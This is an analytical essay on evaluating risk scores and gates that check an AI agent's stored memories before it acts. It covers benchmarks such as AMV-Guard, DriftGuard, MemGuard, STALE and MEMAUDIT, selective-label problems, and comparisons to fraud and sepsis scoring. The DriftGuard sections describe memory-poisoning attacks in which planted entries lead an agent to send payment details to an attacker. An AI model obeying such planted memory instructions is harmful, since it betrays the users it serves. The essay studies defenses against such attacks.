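| AMV-Guard | 0% | 100% | 44.17% | 1.22 |

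The harmful execution rate is a share of all evaluated actions, so it is not the miss rate. Safe recall is the share of safe actions that the gate lets through, either immediately or after a check. Coverage is the share of cases in which an approved action runs, including a revised one. Safe recall and coverage matter because a gate that declines every action also has a harmful execution rate of zero. In a development run, AMV-Guard had no harmful executions whether or not it could plan two checks ahead, but its safe recall was 100% when it could and 17% when it could not.

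The policy of checking everything still let through many harmful actions because it proceeds after its checks regardless of the remaining risk. AMV-Guard accounts for that risk and stopped all 400 harmful actions in the test set. If these actions were independent, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate would be about 0.75%, but they are variations on messaging and three kinds of settings task, so the real uncertainty is larger. Repeating the test with three random seeds for the checks doesn't reduce that uncertainty, since AMV-Guard's results were the same each time.

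The 0% also excludes 40 cases in which the agent initially proposed the wrong action. Harm occurred in 7.03% of all episodes.

Harm in this experiment includes failures from which the agent can recover. Without a gate, 68.75% of episodes contained a harmful action and 68.23% ended with the task completed, so at least 37% had both. AMV-Guard therefore raised task success only to 73.91%, although it removed most of the harm. With another model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the agent again executed no harmful actions with the gate among the evaluated cases, but task success fell from 77.19% to 70.16%. Developers could judge the gate differently depending on whether they care more about completing tasks or avoiding harmful actions.

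### How well the score itself predicts

AMV-Guard's score estimates the probability that a stored claim is false, the first of the four targets in the coffee shop example. A logistic regression computes it from the claim's age, the trust in its source, the number of supporting and conflicting entries, the agent's stated confidence and several other features. The regression gives true and false claims equal total weight, which distorts its probabilities when one kind is more common. A recalibration step can correct this. The researchers chose among Platt scaling, beta calibration and a form of isotonic regression for this step by testing each on scenario families left out of the fit.

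They then varied the amount of fitting data. The table shows averages over five random subsets, with one pass of the gate and no revised actions.

| Fitting data | ECE | Brier score | Harmful executions | Safe recall | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (raw confidence) | 0.319 | 0.319 | 65.83% | 100% | 99.17% |
| 10% | 0.114 | 0.230 | 3.40% | 86% | 32.07% |
| 25% | 0.123 | 0.230 | 0% | 86% | 28.67% |
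| 50% | 0.108 | 0.218 | 0% | 100% | 33.33% |
| 100% | 0.082 | 0.209 | 0% | 100% | 33.33% |

The gate that relied on raw confidence stopped almost nothing. Using 10% of the data, about 224 cases, was enough to prevent most of the harm, but it also blocked 14% of safe actions.

Between 10% and 25%, harm fell to zero while ECE rose slightly. Both can happen because ECE averages errors over the whole range of scores, whereas the gate's decisions depend on whether each probability is high enough to justify a check or a refusal. A score can therefore become less accurate on average and still lead to more correct decisions. The differences are also small enough to be partly chance, since the harm rate is an average over five subsets and one unusual subset could account for the whole 3.40%.

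The Brier scores suggest a more serious limitation, which is that the fitted score predicts errors little better than a constant forecast would. For raw confidence, the Brier score equals ECE, which happens when every stated probability is 0 or 1. The gate let nearly everything through, so almost all of the stated error probabilities must have been 0. If so, the Brier score is the share of claims that were false, about 32%, and a constant forecast of 32% would have a Brier score of 0.217. The fitted score does worse than that with 10% or 25% of the data, and only slightly better, at 0.209, with all the data.

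On these numbers, the score hardly distinguishes false claims from true ones. Wang and colleagues don't report its AUROC, which would measure this directly. The gate can still work because a probability near 30% is a good reason to run a check, and the check then finds the fault. Fixed rules also help by making the gate decline when it can't verify a required fact or when two checks contradict each other. Two of the eight test families consist of such cases. The experiment is therefore good evidence for checking memories before acting, but weak evidence that age, trust and conflict predict which memories are false.

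A shop would also need far more than 224 orders to repeat the fit. By the same estimate, that smallest sample contains well over 100 false claims. If 2% of remembered addresses are false, a shop would need about 5,000 orders to find 100 false ones.

The researchers never let the estimated probability of a false claim fall below 1%, which matters for expensive goods. The espresso machine's blocking threshold is 0.25%, so a gate with this limit would require a check before any espresso machine ships. That is probably wise given how little information the score provides, but it makes the score irrelevant to the decision.

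### Changing only the stakes

Another test keeps the action and the memory the same and rescales the loss. In 500 cases at each level, AMV-Guard behaved as follows.

| Loss | Cases checked | Harmful executions | Safe completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Medium | 15.8% | 64.2% | 33.6% |
| High | 62.8% | 0% | 33.6% |

When the potential loss is low, the same mistakes are too minor to count as harm, so every policy in the comparison allows harm in 0% of cases. When the loss is high, AMV-Guard checks most cases and prevents all the harm without stopping any safe action. A version of AMV-Guard that ignores the size of the loss allows harm in 64.2% of high-loss cases. A rule based only on the memory's age checks none of these cases and allows harm in 66.4% of them.

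The gate performs much worse at medium loss. Without it, 66.4% of the actions would do harm, and it misses about 97% of those. The beliefs about the memory are the same as at high loss, where they were enough to stop every harmful action, so the cause is probably how the gate values the loss. It may have rated a medium loss just below the size at which its limit on the risk of harm applies, while the evaluation counted that loss as harm.

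This is a reason for developers to test a gate at several levels of stakes. The coffee shop's gate could protect €2,000 machines and let €10 bags of beans through, as intended, while the shop still loses most of the €150 grinders sent to wrong addresses. Testing only the cheapest and most expensive products would miss this problem.

### Unfamiliar tools and a second environment

A gate can check a memory only if the action's dependence on that memory has been identified. AMV-Guard identifies these dependencies with a language model and a set of rules. In tests with 158 evaluated actions each, the rate of harmful executions was 0% for familiar tools, 8.23% for new kinds of tool, 10.13% for requests in unstructured language and 15.19% for new subject areas. Safe recall stayed at 100%. The share of critical dependencies that the gate found fell only to between 92% and 96%, so a few missed dependencies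 caused many of the harmful executions. Calibrating the score can't fix this, because overlooked memories aren't scored.

Wang and colleagues also tested the gate in AppWorld, a simulated world of apps in which agents carry out tasks by writing code. They ran 100 tasks twice, once with correct memories and once with stale ones. The test was easier than a real deployment in two ways. They recalibrated the score on AppWorld's development tasks, although they didn't retrain the underlying model. They also combined everything that an action depended on into one condition with one check, so the experiment didn't test whether the gate could find the dependencies or choose among several checks.

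| | No gate | AMV-Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful executions | 18.95% (13.68–23.50) | 7.89% (4.35–11.83) |
| Safe recall | 100% | 70.53% (61.29–79.79) |
| Coverage | 100% | 57.37% (48.92–65.96) |
| Task success | 35.50% (27.00–44.00) | 28.00% (20.50–36.50) |

The brackets give 95% intervals from resampling the tasks. The 7.89% is not directly comparable with ToolSandbox's 0%, because far fewer actions here were harmful to begin with. Harmful executions among the 190 evaluated actions fell from 36 to 15, a 58% reduction, compared with 100% in ToolSandbox. The gate also failed to execute about 30% of the safe actions, whereas it executed all of them in ToolSandbox.

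The intervals leave little doubt that the gate reduced harm, but they don't establish that it beats a simpler version that plans its checks in advance, which had 8.42% harmful executions (interval 4.74% to 12.50%). The fall in task success could also be due to chance. By the point estimates, the gate prevented harm in 19 of the 200 episodes and completed 15 fewer tasks. Ignoring the overhead of the checks, it was worth using if preventing a harmful episode matters more than about 0.8 of a completed task.

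These intervals account for variation in which AppWorld tasks were drawn, but not for a change of environment. They also don't show how the gate would perform in AppWorld without local recalibration. A team that installs a score with its original settings skips that recalibration, so even 7.89% may be optimistic for it. The researchers do not report the calibration error for AppWorld, so it is unclear whether poor probabilities or unreliable checks caused the remaining harm.

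The AppWorld figures give a useful measure of how often stale memory causes harm. They imply that about half of the evaluated actions (95) came from episodes with stale memory, and that 36 of these did harm when nothing stopped them. That is 38%, close to the 40% in the shop's invented figures for false addresses.

### DriftGuard replays a task with one memory changed

*DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) changes the memory itself, whereas AMV-Guard's experiments change the world around it. *DriftGuard* studies poisoned memory, such as a routine-looking entry that makes an airline-booking agent send payment details to an attacker. The example also includes a harmless entry that looks suspicious, so reading the entries is not enough to identify the harmful one.

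The agent retrieves four memories before each action. For each memory in turn, the researchers restore the saved state and run the rest of the task twice, once with the memory as it is and once after a language model has removed any harmful instruction from it. Both runs use the same tools, settings and random seed. The comparison gives four yes-or-no labels:

- **Action change:** the agent's next action differs in its tool, its arguments or its order of steps.
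- **Attack removal:** an attack succeeds with the original memory and fails with the cleaned one.
- **Violation removal:** the agent breaks a rule only with the original memory.
- **Task recovery:** the task fails with the original memory and succeeds with the cleaned one.

They repeat each pair three times and take a majority vote on each label. The last three labels nearly match the definition of a memory-caused failure, but the first records only a changed action.

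A majority vote over three pairs of runs removes only some of the random noise. Suppose a memory has no effect and the agent fails at random in 10% of runs. If the two runs in each pair were independent, the first would fail and the second succeed 9% of the time, and this would happen in at least two of three pairs 2.3% of the time. Sharing a random seed should make such accidents rarer. A control in which both runs keep the original memory would measure how often they happen, but Pan and colleagues describe no such control. This rate matters because true effects are also rare in one of their benchmarks, occurring for under 3% of memories with one agent.

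Changing one memory at a time can also miss real causes. If the coffee shop has stored the old address in two entries, correcting only one may still leave the parcel going to the wrong place, so the test identifies neither entry as a cause. In one of the published attack examples, three of the four retrieved memories contain the same planted rule. The researchers acknowledge that their labels don't capture interactions between memories. They also discard pairs in which the cleaning failed or damaged useful content, so their results don't cover harmful entries that are hard to clean.

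Replaying every order several times would be too slow for a live gate, so Pan and colleagues use the labels to train a 7-billion-parameter language model to predict all four effects before the agent acts. A memory's risk score is the highest of the four predictions. In a test on 100 tasks, scoring memories and rewriting the risky ones added 1.52 seconds per task.

### What DriftGuard's ranking results show

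MPBench, which contains six classes of memory-poisoning attack, was the hardest of the three benchmarks for ranking memories. The base rate here is the share of retrieved memories that had an effect in the replays.

| Agent's model | Base rate | AUROC | AUPRC | Recall at a 10% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | 2.66% | 0.784 | 0.218 | 47.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 3.71% | 0.772 | 0.209 | 48.3% |
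| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4.12% | 0.833 | 0.242 | 55.2% |

The score contains information about cause, since its AUPRC is more than five times the base rate for every model. The best alternative was Claude Opus 5 with a few labelled examples, which reached an AUROC of 0.729 and an AUPRC of 0.130 with the GPT-5.6 Luna agent. On the other two benchmarks, DriftGuard's AUROC was between 0.91 and 0.94.

The MPBench results are modest as a basis for blocking. With GPT-5.6 Luna and a 10% false-alarm rate, the scorer misses 45% of the harmful memories, and only about 19% of the memories it flags are harmful. If one memory in 1,000 were harmful instead of one in 24, that share would be about 0.5%. The published detection figures also have no uncertainty intervals. The full scorer has an AUPRC of 0.242 in the main comparison and 0.221 in another comparison with the same benchmark and agent, so differences of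 about 0.02 probably mean little.

Removing the record of what the agent had done so far had a much larger effect. AUPRC on MPBench fell from 0.242 to 0.142 and AUROC from 0.833 to 0.783. Shuffling the record lowered them further, to 0.095 and 0.636. This suggests that the danger of a memory depends partly on what the agent is doing when it retrieves it, which counts against scores that a memory store computes once from an entry's age, source and conflicts and then uses for every action.

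### Three thresholds and no calibration test

Pan and colleagues turned the score into a defence by choosing the threshold with the best F1 on held-out data from each of three further benchmarks. The thresholds were 0.033 for Mem2ActBench, 0.081 for STATE-Bench and 0.093 for DBBench. If the score exceeds the threshold, a language model rewrites the memory before the agent sees it, so a false alarm does less harm than a blocked order would.

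DriftGuard worked well against the attacks tested. On Mem2ActBench, planted memories that wait for a trigger succeeded 77.4% of the time without a defence and 3.3% with DriftGuard, while task success rose from 11.5% to 56.1%. Although rewriting a memory is a mild intervention, setting the threshold near zero made task success collapse on all three benchmarks, because the system then rewrote almost every memory.

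Nearly a factor of three separates the lowest threshold from the highest, so a developer can't copy one from another benchmark. The values also suggest that the scores are not calibrated probabilities. The threshold that maximises F1 on a calibrated score is half the best F1. Flagging everything gives an F1 of 2b/(1 + b), where b is the share of memories with a positive label, so the best threshold for a calibrated score can't be below b/(1 + b). In the training data, the attack label alone is positive for 18% to 22% of memories. If the held-out data are similar, these are the lowest thresholds one would expect:

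| Benchmark | Chosen threshold | Minimum for a calibrated score |
|---|---|---|
| Mem2ActBench | 0.033 | 0.179 |
| STATE-Bench | 0.081 | 0.164 |
| DBBench | 0.093 | 0.154 |

Part of the gap comes from how the score combines its predictions. The threshold search counts a memory as positive if any of the four effects occurs, but the score is only the largest of the four probabilities. If each effect had an independent 10% chance, the score would be 0.10, but the chance of at least one effect would be 0.34. The chance of any effect can be at most four times the largest probability. That is enough to explain the thresholds for STATE-Bench and DBBench, but not for Mem2ActBench, where four times 0.033 is 0.132, still below 0.179. Either the individual predictions for Mem2ActBench are also too low, or so few memories score between 0.033 and 0.179 that the exact threshold hardly matters.

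The appendix has no reliability diagram, ECE or Brier score, so it doesn't show how well the scores are calibrated. It plots the score distributions for memories with and without each effect. Memories with the effect tend to score higher, which is evidence of discrimination but not calibration. The researchers also prove that the predictions approach the true probabilities as the training data grow without limit, provided the learning errors vanish. This is a reason to expect reasonable calibration from a large enough sample, but it can't replace a test on the sample they had.

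A developer would therefore have to recalibrate DriftGuard's score before using it with the cost formula.

### Judging a memory by the task that produced it

Some memories are lessons rather than facts, such as which command fixes a certain error. *MemGuard* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) scores these lessons by the task they came from. A language model reviews the finished task and rates whether the agent completed it, whether the evidence fits, whether the steps were valid and whether the lesson is general. The system activates a lesson only if the rating is at least 0.70 and the confidence at least 0.60. It stores both numbers with the lesson and later uses them to rank lessons and resolve conflicts.

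The researchers compared 51,896 of the reviewer's verdicts with the benchmarks' own results, which the system had no access to. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on successes and on failures, was 88.1%, and the reviewer accepted 9.3% of failed tasks as successes. These figures imply that it correctly accepted about 85% of successes. If an agent fails at two-thirds of its tasks, about 18% of those the reviewer accepts will be failures. In one audit, later checks kept 38 of 60 wrongly accepted lessons out of active memory.

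This large test uses recorded outcomes from the old task, so it doesn't measure whether the lesson causes a failure when the agent uses it again. For example, a delivery in March can deserve full marks for that task even if the address is wrong by June.

MemGuard's other experiments come closer to testing reuse because they alter the memory store and measure later tasks. With one model, switching off the maintenance that merges, resolves and archives entries lowered success on WebArena, a benchmark of web tasks, from 58.4% to 52.0%. When the researchers simulated a 30% error rate in the verdicts, the full system lost 0.3 to 2.6 fewer percentage points than a version that used the verdicts only to filter new lessons. So the quality of the store affects results. But these experiments change many entries at once, so they can't show whether an entry with a confidence of 0.6 fails more often than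 one with 0.9.

### Changes that nobody announces

Scores like AMV-Guard's count conflicts between entries, which works only if the system recognises them. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests cases where new information makes an old memory false without openly contradicting it. For example, a user who lives in Seattle mentions setting up utilities for a new flat in Portland, or a user who cycles to work mentions a broken leg. The benchmark has 400 such scenarios inside conversation histories of up to 150,000 tokens. Language models generated the scenarios and experts reviewed them.

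Each scenario has three questions. One asks directly whether the old fact still holds. Another assumes that it does, for example by asking for a bicycle maintenance plan. The third asks for help with something that depends on the change, such as a commuting plan, without mentioning either fact. The best model got 55.2% right overall. A language model marked the answers and agreed with human judges 95.8% of the time. Chao and colleagues found that systems often retrieved the new information but failed to act on it.

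A conflict count of zero may only mean that nobody recognised the conflict, so it isn't evidence that the memory is current. The results also show that having the right information in the store doesn't guarantee the right action, so a score based on whether a newer entry exists would underestimate the risk.

The benchmark can't measure false alarms, however, because every scenario contains a change. A gate that declared every memory outdated would do well on the direct question. Some of the changes are also only probable. In one example, a user used to life in Portland finds a scorpion in a boot during dry, hot weather, and the system should conclude that the user has moved. But the user could be on holiday. In a shop, the system should respond to that message by asking about the address rather than deleting the old one.

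### Cause and frequency

Experiments that plant faults in memory can show that a particular memory caused a particular failure, and how often a gate stops failures of that kind. They can't show how often such failures happen in normal use, because the experimenter chose how many faults to plant. For example, a relevant change occurs in every STALE scenario, about two-thirds of AMV-Guard's ToolSandbox tests and about half of its AppWorld episodes, but these shares don't estimate how often such changes would occur for an agent used in a coffee shop.

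A developer could in principle correct for an artificial overall rate, but an artificial mix of faults is harder to correct for. Suppose a gate stops every failure caused by an open contradiction and misses 60% of those caused by a customer who moved without saying so. If a tester plants equal numbers of both, the miss rate is 30%. If nine in ten real failures come from unreported moves, it is 54%. To reweight the results, the developer needs to know the real mix and a separate miss rate for each kind of fault, which Wang and colleagues say they don't yet report. The mix is even harder to correct for with attacks like those of Pan and colleagues, because attackers choose their methods after seeing the defence.

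Experimenters can make the faults less artificial by letting them arise during harmless use. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) fills an agent's memory with up to 20,000 tokens of benign, unrelated work, then gives it realistic developer tasks. In a separate set of office tasks, it compares eight memory designs with an agent that has no memory. The paper counts a violation as memory-induced only if the agent first retrieved a contaminating entry, so the rate of such retrievals is an upper limit on the rate of these violations. A monitor can therefore estimate the risk at retrieval, before the agent writes a response. The researchers still chose the tasks, so the measured rates apply to a test suite and may differ in deployment.

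For the shop, it helps to split the rate of harm into two factors:

P(harm from a false address) = P(address is false) × P(harm | address is false).

An experiment can estimate the second factor, the chance that a false address leads to harm. If that chance is 38%, as in AppWorld, and 2% of remembered addresses are false, about 0.8% of orders would end in harm. At €50 a parcel, the expected loss is €0.38 per order. If 12.5% of addresses are false, as in the shop's first set of figures, about 4.7% of orders would end in harm and the expected loss rises to €2.38. The shop can find out which error rate is closer by asking a random sample of customers to confirm their addresses.

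## Outcomes from ordinary agent runs and deployed scores

Asking customers to confirm their addresses gives the shop an error rate for only one kind of memory. Measuring how often memories of any kind mislead an agent in its normal work requires following runs without planted faults. Xu, Li and Xu (2026) did this for coding agents in *Delivered, Not Used*.

### Memory in 8,000 coding runs

Xu and colleagues tested agents with three memory systems, in four configurations, on SWE-bench Verified. This is a set of 500 coding tasks from 12 Python projects, with automatic tests that decide whether a fix works. They ran the whole set four times with each configuration (8,000 runs) and four times without memory. One of the systems, MemGovern, supplies a fixed library of cards based on old GitHub discussions. The other two build up memories from earlier tasks.

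A second language model then judged the memories in each run. It compared each memory with the information the agent already had, looked for later actions that used a detail found only in that memory, and followed the consequences to the end of the run. To call a memory harmful, it needed evidence that the memory had misled the agent or wasted its effort. A program checked that the judge had read the relevant steps in full, but Xu and colleagues have not measured how well the judge's verdicts agree with human verdicts.

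The judge assessed 172,194 memory entries and found that the agents had acted on 714. Of those, 421 helped, 16 did harm, 64 made no difference, and the evidence for the other 213 was inconclusive. Between 2.2% and 32% of the entries the agents acted on were therefore harmful, depending on how many of the inconclusive cases did harm.

These effects hardly show in the task results. Of 383 runs in which a memory helped, 89 failed, and of 16 in which a memory did harm, 5 passed. In one of those 5, a memory about a different bug sent the agent to the wrong component, but a test ruled that component out and the agent then fixed the right one. The agent also failed 87 runs on tasks it had solved all four times without memory. Only one of those runs contained a harmful use of memory, and in 80 the agent had not acted on any memory.

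### Why task failure is a poor label

The published success rates make it possible to set memory harm against task failure. Three runs without a test result are left out.

| | Task failed | Task passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful use found | 11 | 5 | 16 |
| No harmful use found | 2,157 | 5,824 | 7,981 |
| Total | 2,168 | 5,829 | 7,997 |

If a developer labelled every failed run a memory failure, about 0.5% of those labels would be correct, and the developer would miss 5 of the 16 harmful cases.

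Task-failure labels can reverse the ranking of two scores. A perfect score would give 1 to the 16 harmful runs and 0 to the rest, but its AUROC against these labels is only 0.502. A score that ignores memory and only counts how often the agent failed the same task without it has an AUROC of 0.96, because the agent tends to fail the same tasks with or without memory.

The judge may have missed some harm, because an irrelevant entry can distract an agent without leaving a trace in its actions. But success rates were between 72.65% and 73.35% with memory and 72.95% without, and the 95% intervals for the differences stay within 1.55 percentage points of zero, which limits how much net harm there can have been. Chance also explains many new failures, since each of two runs without memory solved about 18 tasks that the other didn't.

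Falsity would also have been a poor label. The evidence contradicted only 3 of the 16 harmful entries, and 5 others contained irrelevant advice that the agent followed anyway. Another 10 entries that the evidence contradicted helped, for example because testing a wrong fix revealed the real cause of a bug. A false entry is probably more dangerous in the coffee shop, where the agent can't run a test to see whether the parcel will arrive.

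8,000 runs are too few to calibrate a score for this kind of harm. A 5% bound on the miss rate needs 59 failures, which would take about 29,500 runs at the observed rate of 16 harmful runs in 8,000. The 16 cases also aren't independent. Two MemGovern cards account for 7 of them, so the 16 involve at most 11 distinct memories. One of the cards harmed the same Django task in all four runs because it summarised a proposal to remove an optimisation that the accepted fix kept.

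### Attributing a failure in stages

*MEMAUDIT* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to sort failures before attributing them to memory. Its benchmark has 50 simulated users, each with 31 hidden facts such as a skill, a past event or a preference. An agent helps each user with 31 ordinary tasks in which the user has chances to reveal these facts. A language model then tries to reconstruct each fact from the agent's memory.

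Task success is again uninformative, since an agent with no memory completed 99.9% of the tasks. When a fact is poorly reconstructed, the benchmark therefore looks for the reason in three steps:

1. Could the task have prompted the user to reveal the fact? If not, the task design is at fault.
2. Did the user reveal enough in the conversation? If so, the memory system is at fault.
3. If the user didn't, had the agent approached the topic? If it hadn't, the agent is at fault, and otherwise the simulated user was too reticent.

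With A-Mem, a system that stores linked notes, the model reconstructed 950 of the 1,550 facts when it could read the whole store. Of the 600 low scores, the procedure attributed 500 to memory, 45 to task design, 51 to the agent and 4 to the simulated user. When the model could see only the five best search results, the number of reconstructed facts fell to 769 and the number of low scores attributed to memory rose to 578.

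The labels are approximate. The number attributed to the agent or the simulated user also rose, from 55 to 154, although the conversations were the same. Ma and colleagues explain that a search can miss weak evidence or evidence from another task, and they warn against interpreting the rise as a change in behaviour. In 71 of 86 cases, human reviewers agreed with the judge about whether the user had revealed a fact. Among 30 supposed memory failures, they confirmed that the user had revealed the fact in 22.

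The coffee shop could ask similar questions about a lost parcel, such as whether the delivery depended on a remembered address and, if so, whether the customer had given the right one. These questions exclude the out-of-stock orders. But if a customer has moved and told nobody, the parcel still counts as a memory-caused failure, even though the memory system did nothing wrong. On the other hand, many of the benchmark's memory failures happen because the system never saved a fact, and a gate can't score an entry that doesn't exist.

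### A working gate hides its own results

All those runs went ahead, so nearly all have a result, but once a gate is live, the blocked actions have none. Suppose a developer uses score A from the earlier comparison to block the 200 riskiest of 1,000 actions, and these include 90 of the 100 that would have failed. The log then contains results for 800 actions, all with the same score, and 10 failures. The score's true AUROC is 0.889, but its AUROC in the log is 0.5, so it looks worthless because the gate blocked all the higher-scoring actions. The failure rate in the log is 1.25% instead of 10%, which may persuade someone that the gate is unnecessary.

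Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem*. Their example is bail, where a court must release a defendant to learn whether he would return for trial. The same problem affects any gate that blocks, including developers' monitors of agent actions.

In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) recalls encountering this problem at a company that made very small loans. The company could use repayment records to check whether a model was right to be stricter than the loan officers. It had no such records for applicants the officers had refused, so it couldn't check whether the model was right to approve them. He also points out that defaults cost the lender money, while a wrong refusal mostly hurts the applicant. Similarly, lost parcels appear in the shop's accounts, but a customer who gives up after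 a needless block may not.

The shop can therefore use its log to test a stricter threshold but not a more lenient one. The gate in the first section let through 865 of 1,000 orders, and 10 of those did harm. If a new threshold would allow another 75 orders, the shop would know only that between 10 and 85 of the allowed orders would do harm. D'Amour describes such bounds, which widen with the share of cases that the current system refuses and the new one would accept.

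Statisticians often correct a biased sample by giving extra weight to cases that resemble the missing ones. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) argue in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that such corrections often fail here, even when every relevant factor is recorded. A gate with a fixed threshold is an extreme example because no allowed action scores above the threshold, so there are no cases in that range to give extra weight to.

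*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains exact estimates under two conditions. First, given the recorded information, whether an outcome is visible must be unrelated to the outcome itself. Second, every kind of case must have some chance of being seen. An automatic gate meets the first condition because it decides from recorded information alone, but it fails the second because high-scoring actions have no chance of being seen. If staff sometimes overrule the gate after an unlogged phone call, the first condition may fail too.

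### Releasing a few blocked actions at random

Letting some blocked actions through at random makes it possible to estimate how many would have failed. Suppose the gate has blocked 1,000 orders for €50 boxes of coffee, and the shop can fix a mistaken order by sending another box. If the gate releases 50 of these orders at random and 10 fail, its estimated precision, the share of blocked orders that would have failed, is 20%. The 95% interval is about 11% to 33%, or between about 110 and 330 of the 1,000 orders.

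This is enough for a decision because the whole interval lies above the 10% threshold for a €50 box. The experiment costs €500 in lost boxes and saves €250 by avoiding blocks that cost €5 each. However, the result only supports blocking these orders on average. Orders that score just above the threshold may still fail less than 10% of the time.

The release also makes it possible to estimate the miss rate. If the gate allowed another 9,000 orders and 45 of them failed, about 245 orders would have failed without the gate. The gate misses 45 of those, or 18%. The ends of the precision interval give a range of about 12% to 29%.

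In *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a talk published in 2018, Manapat describes how the payments company Stripe used this method against card fraud. Stripe's model blocked payments with a score above 50. When Manapat's team retrained it a year later with the same features and algorithm, the new version performed much worse in validation. The old model had been blocking payments, so their outcomes were missing from the new data. Manapat doesn't think changes in criminals' behaviour explain such a large drop. His remedy starts with allowing a random 5% of the payments the model would block, and counting each one 20 times in later training and testing.

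The shop spends less on orders that will almost certainly fail if it releases a larger share of those near the threshold and a smaller share of those at the top of the scale. Each released order must then be weighted by one divided by its chance of release. Suppose that, of 1,000 blocked orders, 700 score just above the threshold and 300 score much higher. The shop releases 10% of the lower-scoring group, and 7 of those 70 orders fail. It releases 1% of the higher-scoring group, and 2 of those 3 fail. The estimate is 7 × 10 + 2 × 100 = 270 failures, or 27% of the blocked orders. If one of the two high-scoring failures had arrived safely, the estimate would be 17%. Manapat reports the same problem at Stripe, where the estimates jumped whenever a payment with a very large weight entered or left the 90-day window.

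He also warns that the released events must be independent. Someone with a stolen card may try it ten times in a row, so Stripe has to allow or block the whole payment session. For agent memory, the natural unit is again the entry, so the shop should make a single decision to release or block all the orders that depend on one remembered address.

### Four ways to get labels

Random release is one of several ways to learn about actions that a gate would block, and they don't all label the same target.

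| Method | What it labels | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | Harm or task failure, for every action | Whether memory was the cause |
| Random release | Harm or task failure, for a sample of blocked actions | The cause, and the risk of actions too dangerous to release |
| Human review | A reviewer's opinion of the action | What would have happened |
| Checking the memory without acting | Whether the entry is false | Whether it would have changed the action or done harm |

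In shadow mode, the system calculates and records the score but blocks nothing. This gives the most complete data, but it also lets through every failure the gate could have prevented. It suits the weeks before the gate launches, when the shop is shipping without one anyway. It works less well for testing a new score behind an old gate, because the orders the old gate blocks have no outcomes to compare with the new score.

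Human review doesn't lose any parcels, but reviewers see much the same record that the score is based on. If the customer moved yesterday, the reviewer will probably still approve the old address. Reviewers may also be suspicious of the same things that raise the score, such as old or conflicting memories, and their agreement then makes the score look better than it is. Hiding the score from reviewers and mixing some allowed orders in with the blocked ones helps.

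Checking the memory is the only safe way to get factual labels for irreversible actions. The shop can phone 200 customers whose espresso machines the gate has held back and ask where they live. If 60 addresses are false, the gate's precision for falsity is 30%. If 40% of false addresses lead to harm, and the blocked orders are typical in that respect, its precision for harm is about 12%. Both checking and releasing the same orders gives more information. If 8 of the 10 failures among the 50 released boxes involve a false address, about 16% of the blocked orders look like memory-caused failures.

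Counterfactual replay isn't available in live use, but the shop could establish cause by withholding memories at random, so that in some orders the agent has to ask for the address instead of using the remembered one. Xu and colleagues mention *Causal Memory Policy*, a method that randomises which memories an agent retrieves, with known probabilities, to estimate how useful they are. This approach gives an average effect rather than a label for each order, and it takes a lot of data. If 5% of orders fail with memory and 3% without, each group needs about 1,500 orders for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

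### Backtesting a fraud score

Payment fraud is an example of risk scoring that can draw on a long record of outcomes. Stripe advises its card-issuing customers to backtest its fraud score on their own data before they choose a threshold, on a documentation page now marked as deprecated. Stripe scores each authorisation from 0 to 99 and labels the risk as normal or high. In its example, a customer might find that payments scored above 20 are particularly risky for its business even when they are labelled "normal".

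Stripe gives approximate results for three settings:

| Goal | Precision | Share of fraud caught | Share of volume affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent fraud | 10–15% | 25–30% | 0.06–0.07% |
| Balance the two | 15–20% | 20–25% | 0.02–0.04% |
| Approve more payments | 25–30% | 10–15% | 0.01–0.02% |

These figures imply that roughly 3 in 10,000 payments are fraudulent. Even with Stripe's data, most of the payments it flags are legitimate, and the strictest setting misses at least 70% of fraud. Developers who claim that their memory score does much better on rare failures should describe how they obtained those results.

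A shop can run a backtest before it installs a gate, because its past orders went ahead regardless of risk. It needs the memory store as it was at the time of each order. If staff corrected an address after a parcel went missing, scoring the corrected entry would make a failed order look safe. The shop also needs to wait for late results. Manapat notes that a cardholder may take two months to dispute a payment, so Stripe left a 60-day gap between the newest data it used and the launch of a model.

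### The Epic Sepsis Model

In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes software for hospital records, released a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of American hospitals installed it. Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 from three sites. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled outside studies covering 922,754 cases and found an AUROC of 0.65. Earlier research on admitted patients, cited in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, found that the model detected 33% of sepsis cases at standard thresholds and that 12% of its alerts were correct.

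*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) suggests reasons for the gap. The model's developers compared it with outcome labels that weren't clinical. The model also used antibiotics as a predictor, though doctors often give them because they already suspect an infection. A memory score would have a similar flaw if it counted a conflict that staff recorded only after the customer complained.

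The second version of Epic's sepsis model came out in 2022. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, while the old version ran silently in the background. AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92 for the new model and between 0.65 and 0.84 for the old one. But the threshold at which the new model caught 60% of sepsis cases was 14 in Michigan, 29 in Oregon, 35 at MetroHealth in Cleveland and 37 at Emory in Atlanta. At those thresholds, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. The thresholds differed even though all four systems had tuned the model on their own patients, so a developer has little reason to expect an agent-memory threshold from one deployment to work in another.

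The 60% also leaves out some patients. On Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from the first hour if a blood count wasn't yet available, and so excluded patients who developed sepsis in that time. In Michigan these were 30.1% of all sepsis cases. If they count as missed, the model caught about 42% of all cases. A memory gate can also look better than it is if its maker leaves out failures involving entries the gate never scored.

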